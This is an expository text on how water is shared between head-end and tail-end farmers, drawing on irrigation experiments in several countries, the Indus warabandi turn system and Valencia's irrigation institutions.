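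Because positions were assigned by lottery, A was no richer or better connected than E on average, so the researchers can attribute the unequal taking to position. But players who know they are in front by luck may feel less entitled to the water than a farmer whose family has owned the first field for generations. In the Nepalese study of three canals, farmers at the head said they should have priority. The experiments may therefore understate how much real head-enders take.

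A real farmer who takes all the water tonight also has to face his neighbors tomorrow, and they can refuse to lend him an ox or let their children marry his. In the game, players couldn't be certain afterwards who had invested what, and they couldn't complain or bargain. Conversation and fines change the results considerably in other experiments. Without them, the game is a hard test of cooperation, and the groups still earned clearly more than 50.

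We can learn little from the game about canals where upstream farmers can manage alone. A's tokens alone never produced any water, so every group depended on people further down, much as upstream farmers in Nepal do when the headworks must be rebuilt each year. An experimenter could change the table so that A's 10 tokens alone produced 15 units of water. If A then took more and the tail got less, this would support Ostrom's account of permanent headworks, and donors' choices of where to build could not explain the result.

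Janssen and colleagues found no significant difference in investment between groups from irrigation villages and groups of fishers, foresters or students. The irrigators in Thailand had the highest average of any group in the study, at 6.51 tokens, while those in Colombia invested 3.97, about the same as the students in Bogotá. With only eight irrigation groups and a large difference between the two countries, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who made their living from natural resources invested about a third of a token more than other villagers. There was also weak evidence that players at A from irrigation villages took a larger share of the water than other players at A, perhaps because they were used to going first.

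## Experiments: communication, sanctions and uncertain supply

The players in the Colombian and Thai villages could not discuss how much to invest, or complain to whoever had taken their water. In other experiments, players could talk, faced the threat of fines, had a local authority to turn to, or had an unreliable water supply. Talking has the best record of helping tail-enders, although it did little in some places.

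### A canal in real time

In *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* (2011), Janssen, Anderies and Joshi had students run a simulated canal together and exchange free-form messages. Investment and joint earnings rose to high levels. Players at the head chose to limit what they took, and players at the tail responded by investing. In a paper with the same title, Johannes Jarke-Neuert repeated the experiment in a different laboratory, with a plan registered in advance, and found the same pattern, but stronger.

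Anderies and three colleagues describe a closely related game played by 21 groups of five Arizona students. A round began with 40 seconds of text chat. Each player then decided how many of 10 tokens to invest in the canal, and for the next 50 seconds everyone opened and closed their gates as the water flowed past.

Water had diminishing returns in this game, unlike in the village game. A player who collected 500 cubic feet for their crops earned 20 tokens, and one who stopped at 300 still earned 15. If the players at the front took all they could use, A and B would each harvest 20 tokens, C would harvest 19, and D and E would get nothing, for a total of 59. A cooperative group could harvest 70, with 15 each for the first four players and 10 for E, so A would give up only 5 tokens by holding back.

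The canal also wore out, normally losing 25 points of its condition every round. Each token invested restored one point, and the canal carried no water at 45 points or below. Anderies and his colleagues calculated that a fully cooperative group would earn 978 tokens over ten rounds and a selfish one 575. Selfish players would invest a little in the second and third rounds and then let the canal fail, leaving them only the tokens they kept. The real groups averaged about 771, roughly halfway between the two.

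Every group in this game could chat, so the result does not show how much of the cooperation came from talking. Measuring that would require a comparison with groups that could not chat.

### Talk and fines in Colombia and Kenya

Cardenas, Rodriguez and Johnson (2010), in *Collective action for watershed management*, made this comparison with 355 residents of four river basins, two in Colombia and two in Kenya. All 71 groups of five began with the basic village game. After ten rounds, 19 groups continued under the same rules. Another 21 could talk face to face before each round, but their promises were not binding.

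The remaining groups had the same quota as the village game, one fifth of the water per player, and the same one-in-six chance of inspection each round. In 15 groups, players caught over the quota gave up the excess and 6 more units (the high fine). In the other 16, they gave up only the excess (the low fine).

| Average per round, rounds 11–20 | Old rules | Talk | High fine | Low fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
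| Tokens the group invested | 23.6 | 29.5 | 24.1 | 19.9 |
| Water taken by A | 16.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Water taken by B | 10.9 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Water taken by E | 2.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| A's earnings | 21.0 | 21.2 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| E's earnings | 7.7 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Group's earnings | 66.8 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 61.8 |

The earnings in the table are calculated from average investments and water use, and exclude fines. Talk tripled E's water without leaving A worse off. A took slightly more water than under the old rules, but the canal was much fuller, so A's share fell from 40 to 31 percent. Talk was the only treatment in which E earned more than the 10 tokens a player could get by never investing. In a regression that allowed for differences between groups, talk raised investment by about 1.5 tokens per player.

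The gains from communication varied widely by place. In Colombia's Coello basin the average investment rose from 5.4 to 7.4 tokens, while in Kenya's Kapchorean basin it rose only from 4.1 to 4.3. After the game, 88 percent of the Coello players who had been able to talk believed their group had reached an agreement, compared with about a third in the two Kenyan basins. Cardenas and colleagues found no evidence that Kenyans were less likely to keep an agreement once they had one, but they had difficulty reaching one in the few minutes before each round.

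One Kenyan player told the group, "I am getting zero so many times that I will reduce my contribution." This is the tail-enders' threat from the bargaining model, but in that group it did not produce an agreement. Cardenas and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the countries, including less schooling, less experience with piped water and its management, and a custom that everybody should have free access to water. They thought of these reasons after seeing the results, and four basins are too few to tell which of them is right.

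### What talk can do and a fine cannot

The quota limited only how much water players took, but a canal also needs labor. At some points in the village game's table of tokens and water, one extra token brings no more water but five bring a lot. If the five players can talk, they can agree to add one each. The tail-enders can also say how much water they want in return for their work, and everyone can hear whether A agrees.

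The high fine helped the tail, though less than communication did. A took 6.4 fewer units than under the old rules, and E received 2.2 more. B, next in line, took 1.8 more and ended up with more water than A. The group invested about the same as before. On a real canal, a rule that restrains only the first farm could likewise let the second farm take part of the water the first gives up.

Under the low fine, cheating was always profitable, because a player caught over the quota lost only the excess. A's share still fell to 30 percent, perhaps because people learned from the quota what a fair share was. But the group invested less, and E ended up with no more water than under the old rules. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the drop in investment to crowding out, in which a money penalty weakens people's own reasons to cooperate and leads them to treat a shared task as a contest with the inspector.

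The low fine backfired less than the table suggests, because some of the low-fine groups came from Kapchorean, where they had invested only 3.2 tokens per player before anybody mentioned a fine. In the regression, the low fine reduced investment by about a third of a token, which is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of communication.

Punishment by the tail-enders themselves can also provoke the head-enders. Cardenas and colleagues cite an experiment in Tanzania in which upstream players acted more selfishly in the round after downstream players had a chance to punish them.

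### Trust between the top and bottom of a river

The researchers also ran a symmetric game in three of the four basins, with 250 players in 50 groups. Each player had 25 tokens, and the experimenters doubled the group's contributions and divided them equally, so nobody was upstream. Players contributed 41 percent of their tokens in the first ten rounds, and 48 percent in the irrigation game. Giving some players first access to the water therefore did not obviously reduce a group's total contributions, though the comparison is loose because contributions paid off differently in the two games. Within the irrigation game, where a lottery decided the positions, A invested 5.3 tokens and E invested 4.3.

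The games differed more clearly in how players responded to each other. When the others' contributions rose by ten percentage points, a player's own contribution in the next round rose by about 1.6 points in the symmetric game but fell by about 2 points in the irrigation game. Cardenas and colleagues think that tail-enders see little benefit from a bigger total because the extra water goes to those above them. If so, the goodwill that sustains a symmetric group has trouble developing on a canal unless people can talk.

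Cardenas, Rodríguez and Johnson (2015), in *Vertical Collective Action*, report that players who lived in the upper or middle parts of a basin took more water than players from the lower parts, whatever position the lottery gave them. They also report that upstream residents invested more, whereas in their earlier paper these residents invested slightly less. Most groups came from a single village, so the effect of living upstream is hard to separate from other differences between the groups. This makes the evidence on real location weaker than the evidence on assigned position.

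A second experiment in the 2015 paper tested trust directly, with 142 pairs. Upstream and downstream sites were at least 45 minutes apart by car, and two facilitators connected the players by cell phone. Each player learned only whether their partner lived upstream or downstream. Both players started with 8 tokens. The first player could send some to the second, the experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player chose how many to send back. The instructions described tokens from an upstream player as clean water and tokens from a downstream player as payment for it.

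Upstream players sent 47.5 percent of their tokens to downstream partners, but downstream players sent only 32.5 percent to upstream partners. Upstream partners did not return significantly less than others did, so their behavior in the game does not explain the downstream players' distrust. Cardenas and colleagues suspect it came from experience of what upstream neighbors do to the river.

First players did not lose money by holding back, because second players returned only about 0.8 tokens more for each token sent, on top of the roughly 2.1 they gave even when they had received nothing. But together the pair lost 2 tokens for every token the first player kept. Downstream users may similarly hesitate to make side payments to upstream users, even when both sides would benefit.

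### Local authority in Punjab and quotas in Bangladesh

Javaid and Falk (2013) ran a version of the village game with 176 farmers in Pakistan's Punjab province, from eight villages that depend on the Indus canals. Without communication or fines, groups invested close to the level that would have earned them the most. Players at the head and tail invested equally, although the tail-enders earned less. Head-enders took less than they could have. Javaid and Falk say this could be a norm or the calculation of a "stationary bandit", who leaves others enough that they keep investing.

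They then let some groups talk, let others call on a traditional authority, and introduced fines in the rest. They reported in 2013 that talk and authority both raised the tail-enders' earnings, but only authority raised the earnings of the whole group. Javaid and Falk (2015), in *Incorporating local institutions in irrigation experiments*, report that none of the treatments significantly changed investment among 160 farmers. The 2015 abstract does not repeat the claim about authority, so that claim deserves little weight until somebody tests it again. Groups that already invest nearly the best amount have little room to improve, so the Punjab result doesn't show that talk or authority would be useless where cooperation is poor.

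The fines backfired there in a different way than in Colombia and Kenya. Head-enders cut their use so far that the tail-enders could not use all the water that was left, and the group's earnings fell. Suppose a canal carries 100 units and each of five players may take 20. If the first two cautiously take 15 each, 70 units reach the other three, who may take only 60 between them, so 10 units go to waste.

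A quota may also prevent overuse without leaving enough water for tail-enders. *From position to payoff* (Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues, 2026) reports on games played in September 2024 by 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh who irrigate from shared pumps. The farmers played in 12 groups of five for 30 rounds and could not talk. The order in which they took water was partly random, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect. Each place further back reduced a player's earnings by about 2 tokens, so the last of five would earn about 8 fewer than the first if every step had the same effect.

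A quota based on what each crop needs eliminated excessive taking, but farmers with late turns still ran short. Zaman and colleagues conclude that these farmers got less mainly because less water was available when their turn came, and that differences in behavior mattered little. A quota limits what head-enders can take, but a tail-ender entitled to 20 units may still find only 5 in the canal. The study is a preliminary draft based on a small sample of farmers recruited through local irrigation managers.

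### When the supply is uncertain

Shocks might help tail-enders. A head-ender who knows that a flood may destroy the headworks next year has more reason to keep the tail-enders willing to help rebuild them. Anderies and his colleagues proposed this before running their experiment, and introduced shocks in rounds 11 to 20 of the real-time canal game.

Some groups faced variable damage to the canal, and others faced variable river flow. The damage groups learned how bad the damage was before they chose their investment. The river groups had to invest before they knew the flow, as farmers do when they clean a canal before the season begins. In the first ten rounds, the cooperative benchmark was 97.8 tokens a round and the selfish benchmark was 57.5.

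| What varied in rounds 11–20 | Groups | Earned per round, 1–10 | Earned per round, 11–20 | Cooperative benchmark, 11–20 | Selfish benchmark, 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal damage, 15 to 35 points | 5 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 98.4 | 66.7 |
| Canal damage, 10 to 80 points | 6 | 77.2 | 70.7 | 89.7 | 66.7 |
| River flow, 25 to 35 cubic feet a second | 5 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 93.9 | 60.1 |
| River flow, 20 to 40 cubic feet a second | 5 | 79.1 | 69.9 | 91.3 | 60.1 |

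Heavy damage significantly reduced earnings, by 8 percent, as did a highly variable river, by 12 percent. Mild damage went with higher earnings, and a mildly variable river made no significant difference. Some of the losses arose because the shocks left less to earn. Groups with heavy damage earned 79 percent of the cooperative benchmark both before and after the shocks began. But selfish players would have done better in the second half, so these groups' lead over the selfish benchmark shrank from about 20 tokens a round to 4.

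It is unknown whether the shocks made head-enders more generous. Anderies and his colleagues report no test of whether A and B took less water once the shocks began, and players at D and E continued to invest and harvest less than the three players upstream. Greater generosity could explain why earnings rose under mild damage, but so could practice, because no group played the second half without shocks. The researchers suggest that over a longer period, head-enders who have lived through a collapse may learn to share, and may forget the lesson if disasters become rare.

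Groups that had divided their harvests more unequally in the first ten rounds, before the shocks, earned less in the second ten. Groups that scored poorly on a quiz about the game also earned less. Both results come from a regression that estimates ten effects from 21 groups, so they are only suggestive.

The group with the lowest earnings shows how unequal sharing can lead to collapse. The player at D never invested, and explained in the chat that the 50 cents from keeping all 10 tokens was enough. The others could not change D's mind through the chat. E got no water, complained more and more, and invested nothing in several rounds. Offsetting wear took 25 tokens in a normal round, and the other four players had only 40 between them. By round 14 the canal carried no water, and the others never restored it. In the best group, players quickly agreed in the chat to invest 5 tokens each and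 to make sure that those downstream earned something too.

When participants could not communicate, variable rainfall had little effect on cooperation. In the experiment by Baggio and colleagues, 25 invested tokens could bring 16, 40 or 64 units of water, depending on the rain. High variability reduced investment when groups faced the levels of variability in some orders, but slightly raised it when they went from none to low to high. Baggio and colleagues have no explanation for this. *Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* (2012) reports no significant effect of uncertainty in a two-player game, where upstream players gave a larger share of the water to partners who invested more.

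Zaman and colleagues used the Bangladesh games to study how farmers recovered after a shortage. When players simply took water in order, their losses lasted and grew over the following rounds. Under the crop-based quota, the first loss was about as large, but earnings recovered faster. Under rotation with audits and penalties, the first loss may have been slightly larger, and earnings then stabilized. But all the groups played under the three rules in the same order, so some of the faster recovery may have come from experience with the game. The researchers found little sign of learning while a rule was in force, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

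## Fixed turns by the clock: warabandi on the Indus canals

In the village games, rotation changed who took water first, and players near the back of the line invested very little. On the Indus plains of Pakistan and northern India, farmers instead use warabandi, or "fixed turns," in which each farmer gets the whole flow of a small channel for a set time every week, in proportion to the size of his land. Bandaragoda (1998), in *Design and Practice of Water Allocation Rules*, says the method was more than 125 years old and covered about 24 million hectares.

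Head-enders still live nearest the source, but they have no right to water during someone else's turn. If everyone kept to the roster, the flow were steady and the channels didn't leak, a farmer's position would hardly matter.

### How the turns work

The provincial irrigation department runs the main canals and the smaller canals that branch off them, called distributaries. Outlets in the banks of a distributary feed the watercourses, channels that farmers share and maintain. In Bandaragoda's sample of 22 watercourses in Pakistan's Punjab, each served between 16 and 254 cultivators. Irrigation turns begin at the head of the watercourse and move down to the tail, usually over seven days. Once a year the roster should shift by 12 hours, so that the same people don't always irrigate at night.

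Two adjustments complicate the sum. When the water reaches a new farm, it may first have to fill an empty stretch of channel, so the farmer gets extra time for this. When somebody upstream diverts the flow, the water already in the channel keeps running to the farms below, so they lose the equivalent time from their turns. The time per unit of land, $T_U$, and the length of one farm's turn, $T$, are

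$$T_U = \frac{168 - T_F + T_D}{C}, \qquad T = T_U A + t_f - t_d$$

where $C$ is the area the watercourse serves and $A$ is the area of the farm. $T_F$ and $T_D$ are the total filling and draining times on the watercourse, and $t_f$ and $t_d$ are the farm's own. The turns of all the farms add up to 168 hours.

If filling and draining are ignored, a watercourse that serves 400 acres has 168/400, or 0.42, hours a week for each acre, so a 10-acre farm gets 4.2 hours. If filling takes 6 hours in total and draining takes 2, the time per acre becomes 0.41 hours. A 10-acre farm halfway down the channel, with a 15-minute allowance for filling, then gets 4.35 hours. One at the end of a branch, with the same allowance and a half-hour deduction for draining, gets 3.85.

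The rigid roster partly replaced an older arrangement in which big landlords decided who got water. The older arrangement suited the colonial administration but could leave weaker farmers short. As holdings were split up, more people challenged the landlords, disputes multiplied, and canal officers began setting the turns under an act of 1873. Farmers can still agree on turns among themselves, and this informal system survives in parts of southern Punjab and Sindh, where large landowners hold more of the land. Most watercourses in central Punjab have an official schedule.

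### Equal time and unequal water

The formula does not account for seepage. If a quarter of the flow seeps away before it reaches the last of the 10-acre farms, that farmer still has his 4.2 hours, but he gets only as much water as 3.15 hours of the full flow would deliver. Silt and weeds increase the loss by slowing the water and raising its level against leaky banks.

Khepar, Gulati and Yadav (2000), in *A model for equitable distribution of canal water*, estimated that giving farmers equal water would take 0.546 hours per unit of land at the head and 1.219 at the tail, instead of the 0.75 hours everyone had under the old rules. If their model is right, the flow at the tail was about 45 percent of the flow at the head, so with equal times the last farmers got less than half as much water per unit of land as the first.

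The roster also relies on a steady flow. A farmer whose turn falls on Tuesday gets whatever the channel carries that day, and if a canal fault stops the water, he bears the loss alone. Bad days might even out among the farmers on a watercourse over a season, but a crop that misses water at the wrong time can't always recover.

### Outlets without gates

Tail-enders lose more water before it reaches the watercourse. A distributary may have dozens of outlets, and the last watercourses on it can get very little, even if their farmers keep strictly to their turns.

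The outlets have no gates. Engineers set the size and height of each opening so that it passes a flow in proportion to the land it serves when the distributary is running full. For an opening under water, the flow is roughly

$$Q = k a \sqrt{h}$$

where $a$ is the area of the opening, $h$ is the difference between the water levels on its two sides, and $k$ is a constant. A farmer who enlarges the opening by half therefore gets about half as much water again. This is illegal, and common enough to have a local name, "mogha tampering" (a mogha is an outlet).

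Silt can have a similar effect even if nobody touches the outlet. Suppose the water in the distributary normally stands 10 centimeters higher than the water in the watercourse. If silt on the bed raises the water level in the distributary by 5 centimeters, the outlet draws about 22 percent more water. When this happens near the head, less water reaches the tail.

Low flow also upsets the division of water, because the outlets work as designed only when the water is near its proper level. So the department is supposed to close a distributary once the flow drops below about 70 percent of the design flow. The other distributaries then run full for seven or eight days before the closed ones get their turn.

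The design needs little daily management, but distributaries have few if any gates along their length to correct a bad division (Murray-Rust, Lashari and Memon, 2000, *Water Distribution Equity in Sindh Province, Pakistan*). The shortage shows up in the last watercourses, and its cause may be silt, a neighbor taking too much water, or an engineer's decision at the main canal many kilometers away.

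### Measured flows in Punjab and Sindh

A 1988 field study found that the flow entering distributaries varied far more than the design allowed (Bhutta and Van Der Velde 1992, *Equity of water distribution along secondary canals in Punjab, Pakistan*, cited in Bandaragoda). Bandaragoda measured flows in the summer season of 1993. The table below gives the monthly average at outlets on the Mananwala distributary, from head to tail, as a percentage of the design flow.

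| | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributary, at its head | 89 | 88 | 85 | 102 | 103 | 98 |
| Outlet 24 | 135 | 141 | 157 | 195 | 212 | 176 |
| Outlet 43 | 114 | 112 | 98 | 116 | 116 | 115 |
| Outlet 71 | 113 | 113 | 99 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Outlet 87 | 185 | 189 | 176 | 207 | 214 | 212 |
| Outlet 121 | 129 | 128 | 93 | 133 | 129 | 129 |
| Outlet 141 | 38 | 24 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

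The last outlet ran dry in September and October, when the distributary was getting almost exactly its design flow, so a shortage at the source cannot explain the dry tail. In September, outlets 24 and 87 together drew about 81 liters a second more than their design flow, while the last outlet was entitled to 68. Had they left the excess in the canal, some of it would have seeped away or gone into others of Mananwala's 74 outlets, but it was large enough to matter to the tail. The shortage did not build up smoothly along the canal, since the outlets in between mostly drew somewhat more than their share, and in May outlet 87 drew far more than outlet 24.

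Some of the inequality was already in the official design. On another distributary, Pir Mahal, the largest water allowance for a watercourse was about three times the average. Bandaragoda thinks influential people may have pressed for larger outlets when engineers built or altered the canals. Of all 22 sampled outlets, six drew more than 120 percent of their design flow between May and July, and five drew less than 80 percent.

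In Sindh, downstream of Punjab, Murray-Rust and colleagues measured flow at the head of eleven distributaries and at the start of the last third, each as a share of its design flow. Before January 2000, the share at the head averaged about 1.7 times the share at the lower point. That month the army supervised a compulsory desilting of nearly every distributary in the country, and over the next three months the ratio averaged about 1.2. On six of the eleven canals, the lower point then received more water than the head, relative to design. All eleven canals were desilted, leaving none for comparison, and the amount of water entering them also changed, so desilting may not account for all of the improvement. The measurements also don't show problems closer to the end of the canals.

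Murray-Rust and colleagues also measured every watercourse on three of the canals. The best-supplied quarter of watercourses got 2.3 to 6.1 times as large a share of their design flow as the worst-supplied quarter, depending on the canal and season. Between whole distributaries, the ratio was only about 1.5 to 2.2. Shortage made the division more unequal on two of the three canals. On one of these, Dhoro Naro, watercourses at the tail went dry 59 times as often as those at the head in the summer of 1999, although the canal received 95 percent of its design flow on average.

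The absolute values of these figures are uncertain. Most outlets on Dhoro Naro seemed to draw more than 1.3 times their design flow that summer, which is hard to reconcile with the canal itself receiving less than its design flow. Either some design figures are wrong or the readings overstate the flow. Comparisons between outlets should be more reliable, provided the errors were similar along the canal.

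Dry tails are common on these canals but not inevitable. On Bareji, the third canal, supply differed widely between watercourses but showed no trend from head to tail. Shah, Anwar and colleagues (2016) found no such trend on the small Punjab canal they measured. Bandaragoda also reports that I. W. Makin's 1987 study of the Mudki distributary in Indian Punjab found warabandi still working with minor changes, and farmers looking for ways to keep it fair.

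Wescoat, Siddiqi and Muhammad (2018), in *Socio-Hydrology of Channel Flows in Complex River Basins*, show that the problem also starts higher up. In Pakistani Punjab, some ten-day deliveries to whole canals matched the official entitlements far more closely than others. New near-real-time gauges on distributaries also recorded surpluses and deficits under the established schedules.

### The roster that farmers actually follow

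Farmers did not follow the official schedule on any of the 22 watercourses in Bandaragoda's study. They had agreed on different turns, and on many days they departed from those too. On one watercourse, the official roster had 36 turns and the agreed one had 156. The time per hectare ranged from 0.42 to 0.93 hours under the official roster and from 0.47 to 3.29 hours under the agreed one, and some plots on the agreed roster got no canal water.

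Farmers make many of these changes for practical reasons. Two or three neighbors may rotate their slots to share the effect of bad days. A farmer with a very small plot may give his few minutes to a large landowner next door for two or three weeks, in return for enough water to irrigate the whole plot at once. On the Mananwala distributary, farmers lent 20 percent of their turns on a watercourse near the head and 50 percent on one much further down. Sales, which the law doesn't provide for, made up only about 5 percent.

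Unequal turns are not necessarily unfair, since extra time might make up for seepage, and Bandaragoda's figures cannot show whether the long turns went to the tail. But Bandaragoda notes that inequality increased, and reports that a few influential people initiated the changes where water users had no organized group. Small farmers mostly regard the official schedule as fairer than the old informal arrangements. The schedule is useful even when nobody follows it, because a farmer who loses too much can go to the authorities and claim his official turn.

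### Pumping and salt at the tail

Wells have made the shortage at the tail easier to bear. In 1993, groundwater supplied between 16 and 46 percent of the water on one watercourse of the Azim distributary, a seasonal canal in Punjab, and between 77 and 100 percent on a watercourse further down. Bandaragoda found that groundwater use increased toward the tail overall, though the pattern was less clear on Mananwala. In Sindh, tail-enders on Dhoro Naro pumped because they no longer trusted the canal to meet their needs.

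Bandaragoda argues that warabandi helped farmers acquire these wells. Because it spread a little canal water widely, many could earn enough to buy at least a share in one. If the system had fully irrigated some land and left the rest dry, farmers on the dry land would have been too poor to drill. The wells then weakened warabandi, since most departures from the schedule were on watercourses where farmers had groundwater. A farmer with a pump has less reason to quarrel over 20 lost minutes or to help enforce the schedule.

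Groundwater often contains more salt than river water. Crops take up the water and leave most of the salt in the soil, where it builds up unless enough fresh water washes it down. Suppose canal water contains 0.2 kilograms of salt per cubic meter and well water 1.5, and each hectare gets 10,000 cubic meters a year. A farm at the head that takes 70 percent of its water from the canal and the rest from wells adds 5.9 tonnes of salt to each hectare a year. A farm at the tail that takes 20 percent from the canal adds 12.4 tonnes and has less fresh water to wash the salt away. So a tail-ender can get as much water as his neighbors upstream and still lose his harvest over the years.

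The damage depends on the quality of the local groundwater. The data in Murray-Rust and Vander Velde's *Conjunctive use of canal and groundwater in Punjab* (1994) come mainly from places where the groundwater is good or middling, so they cannot show how farmers manage where it is salty. Groundwater is also limited. According to *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* (2025), 73 percent of the irrigation water in Indian Punjab comes from underground, the water table is falling by about 42 centimeters a year, and an official report in 2022 classed 114 of the state's 150 administrative blocks as over-exploited.

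### Why farmers can police a turn but not an outlet

The strongest argument for warabandi is that it needs few guards. A farmer who keeps the water ten minutes too long takes it from one person, the next in line, who knows exactly when his turn begins, needs only a watch to check, and is probably standing at the channel. Monitoring takes the next farmer almost no effort, and if he catches his neighbor he gets his own water back, so monitoring is worth his effort, as it must be in Ostrom and Weissing's game.

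This does not work on the distributary. An oversized outlet takes too much water all day, and the people who go short may live far downstream. They don't know which outlet to blame and would have to measure the flow to prove anything. Inspection is the department's job, which also creates opportunities for bribes. Bandaragoda's figures fit this difference. Official time allocations varied little within a watercourse, and even after farmers changed them, the gaps were usually smaller than the one between outlet 87 and the dry outlet at the end of the same canal.

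Tail-enders on a distributary also lack the leverage that labor gave tail-enders in Nepal. Farmers maintain their own watercourse, but the department is responsible for clearing silt from the distributary, so the farmers at its head lose nothing if those at the tail refuse to work. No study of these canals tests this explanation directly. Javaid and Falk's experiment with Punjabi farmers is compatible with it, because the players had to pay for the canal together and head-enders took less than they could have.

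Supporters of warabandi can point out that disputes were uncommon. Three researchers whom Bandaragoda quotes thought it "little short of a miracle" that the method had imposed such extreme scarcity for so long over so large an area. A 1985 study found that where farmers applied warabandi correctly, yields were comparable to those under a system that delivered water whenever crops needed it. The fixed times also protect small farmers, because flexibility tends to favor the most influential people.

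Critics object that warabandi gives water at set times, whether or not the crop needs it, and that it was designed for much less farming than there is now. The Punjab canals were planned for farmers to plant crops equal to about 75 percent of their land each year. Farmers now plant far more, so turns that once provided barely enough water are now inadequate. Equal water per acre also gives the largest owners the most water, which is fair only if water should be shared according to land.

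### Proposed corrections

The obvious remedy for seepage is to give the tail more time, as Khepar and colleagues propose. Suppose that on the 400-acre watercourse, half the land gets the full flow and the other half, at the tail, gets three quarters of it. With turns of 0.36 hours an acre at the head and 0.48 at the tail, the total is still 168 hours, and every 10-acre farm gets water worth 3.6 hours of the full flow. Each head-end farm loses 0.6 hours' worth of full flow and each tail-end farm gains only 0.45, because a quarter of the water sent to the tail is lost on the way. Together, the fields get about 2 percent less water than before. That is a small loss in return for equal shares, but head-enders can truthfully say that the correction wastes water.

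Khepar and colleagues assume that the soil is the same all along the channel. Where it varies, or where farmers have lined one stretch, somebody would have to measure the losses, and do so again after repairs. Bandaragoda mentions another way to make this correction, by crediting tail-enders with imaginary land when calculating their turns. Nobody had tried it, probably because the extra acres would look arbitrary and the roster would lose its transparency. A farmer can check a turn of 4.2 hours with a watch, but he can't check a seepage estimate that way. The correction also doesn't help a watercourse that has no water, so on a canal like Mananwala the outlets would have to be dealt with first.

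Desilting is the best-supported remedy at that level, though the silt returns. Stricter rotation between distributaries also seems to help. In the summer of 1997, flows on the Sindh canals fell below 70 percent of the design flow on about 15 percent of the days that Murray-Rust and colleagues recorded. In April and May 2000, when water was scarcer, the department closed the canals about twice as often, and they recorded no days that low. Murray-Rust and colleagues consider this good for the farmers at the tail, who were unlikely to get any water on low-flow days. They did not measure how much reached the last farms when the canals were full again.

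Bandaragoda proposes keeping the official schedule as a legal fallback, updating it regularly to reflect changes in ownership, and letting farmers swap and sell their turns openly. A watch lets farmers check turns on a watercourse, and public readings from gauges like those Wescoat and colleagues describe could provide some of the same check on the distributary by showing tail-enders where water went missing. Tail-enders would still need someone with the authority and will to reduce the size of an outlet upstream.

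## Water in proportion to land and labor: Valencia and the zanjeras

On the Indus canals, tail-enders need a government department to stop farmers upstream from enlarging their outlets. Irrigators around Valencia, in eastern Spain, and in Ilocos Norte, in the northern Philippines, have long elected their own officers to guard the water. They also divide the water in proportion to each member's land or the labor he contributes.

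When farmers owe labor in proportion to the water they take, head-enders have a reason to accept a limit. Suppose a canal needs 100 days of upkeep a year, and the farmers on its upper and lower halves each take 50 units of water and work 50 days. If the upper farmers vote themselves 80 units, they also owe 80 days, and the lower farmers' duty falls to 20 days without their having to organize a strike. Crops can use only so much water, so the last few units may not add enough to the upper farmers' harvest to justify the extra work.

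The rule does not stop theft. A farmer who opens his gate at night gets extra water without owing extra work, so a proportional system still needs a way to measure water and catch people who take more than their share.

### Turns that resume where they stopped

On May 29, 1435, 84 farmers who shared two of Valencia's canals met in a monastery to write down their rules. They settled who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, how to elect officials and what fines to charge. Many of the customs were already old, and some predated the Christian conquest of the city in 1238. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes these institutions, drawing on the historian Thomas Glick's study of medieval Valencia and later research by Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson.

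The Turia River feeds eight main canals, which water a plain, or huerta, of 16,000 hectares. More than four fifths of the farms are smaller than one hectare. The right to water belongs to the land. Fields irrigated before the conquest have a right to water in proportion to their size, some other fields get it only when water is abundant, and the rest get none.

The rules for taking water change with the supply. In years of abundance, which are fairly rare, farmers take what they need whenever there is water in their canal. Usually the supply is low for part of the year, and the side canals then take turns. Along each side canal, the water goes from farm to farm, starting at the head. Each farmer opens his gate and takes what his crops need, with no time limit, as long as he wastes none. If he is not ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round.

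When a side canal's turn ends before everyone has irrigated, the next turn starts where the water stopped. This rule protects the tail. Suppose there are ten farms and each turn is long enough for six. The second turn begins with farm 7, reaches farm 10, and then serves farms 1 and 2. After five turns, every farm has irrigated three times. If each turn began again at the head, the first six farms would have irrigated five times and the last four not at all.

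The drawback is that farmers don't know exactly when their turn will come, because it depends on how much water the farmers ahead of them use. Farmers in Murcia and Orihuela, further south, have fixed times, as on the Indus canals, so they know when they will irrigate but not how much water they will get.

In Valencia, the crops that need water most get priority during an extraordinary drought. At first, farmers are expected to shorten their turns and water only those crops. If the drought continues, the canal's officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may irrigate. A tail-ender whose vegetables are wilting can then get more time than a head-ender whose crop can wait.

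### Guards, a weekly court and small fines

The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. He appoints a small staff of guards and ditch-riders, who patrol the channels. The farmers also elect an executive committee with delegates from all the main areas the canal serves. It decides when to close the canal for maintenance and how to organize the work.

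Much of the monitoring takes the farmers no extra effort. A farmer who expects water soon has to be near his gate, where he can watch the farmers ahead of him, as the next farmer in line does on an Indian or Pakistani watercourse. He can also watch the ditch-riders, whom he helps to pay, and they answer to a syndic who can lose his post.

Anyone with a complaint can take it to the Water Court, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. The judges are the syndics of seven canals, who question the people involved in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. After the session the syndics can meet again to decide when all seven canals should switch to the rules for low water, so the irrigators of one canal do not decide on their own when a shortage has begun.

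No record of the court's old proceedings exists, but two books of fines survive from Castellón, a huerta with similar institutions. There were 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent were for attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others were for harm such as flooding a road or a neighbor's field. Two thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once that year.

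Ostrom uses these figures to estimate how often farmers stole water. If about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, the roughly 200 recorded thefts were less than 1 percent of 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 percent. The estimate depends on a guess that a full rotation took about two weeks, and on how many thefts the guards missed, which can't be known from the book of fines.

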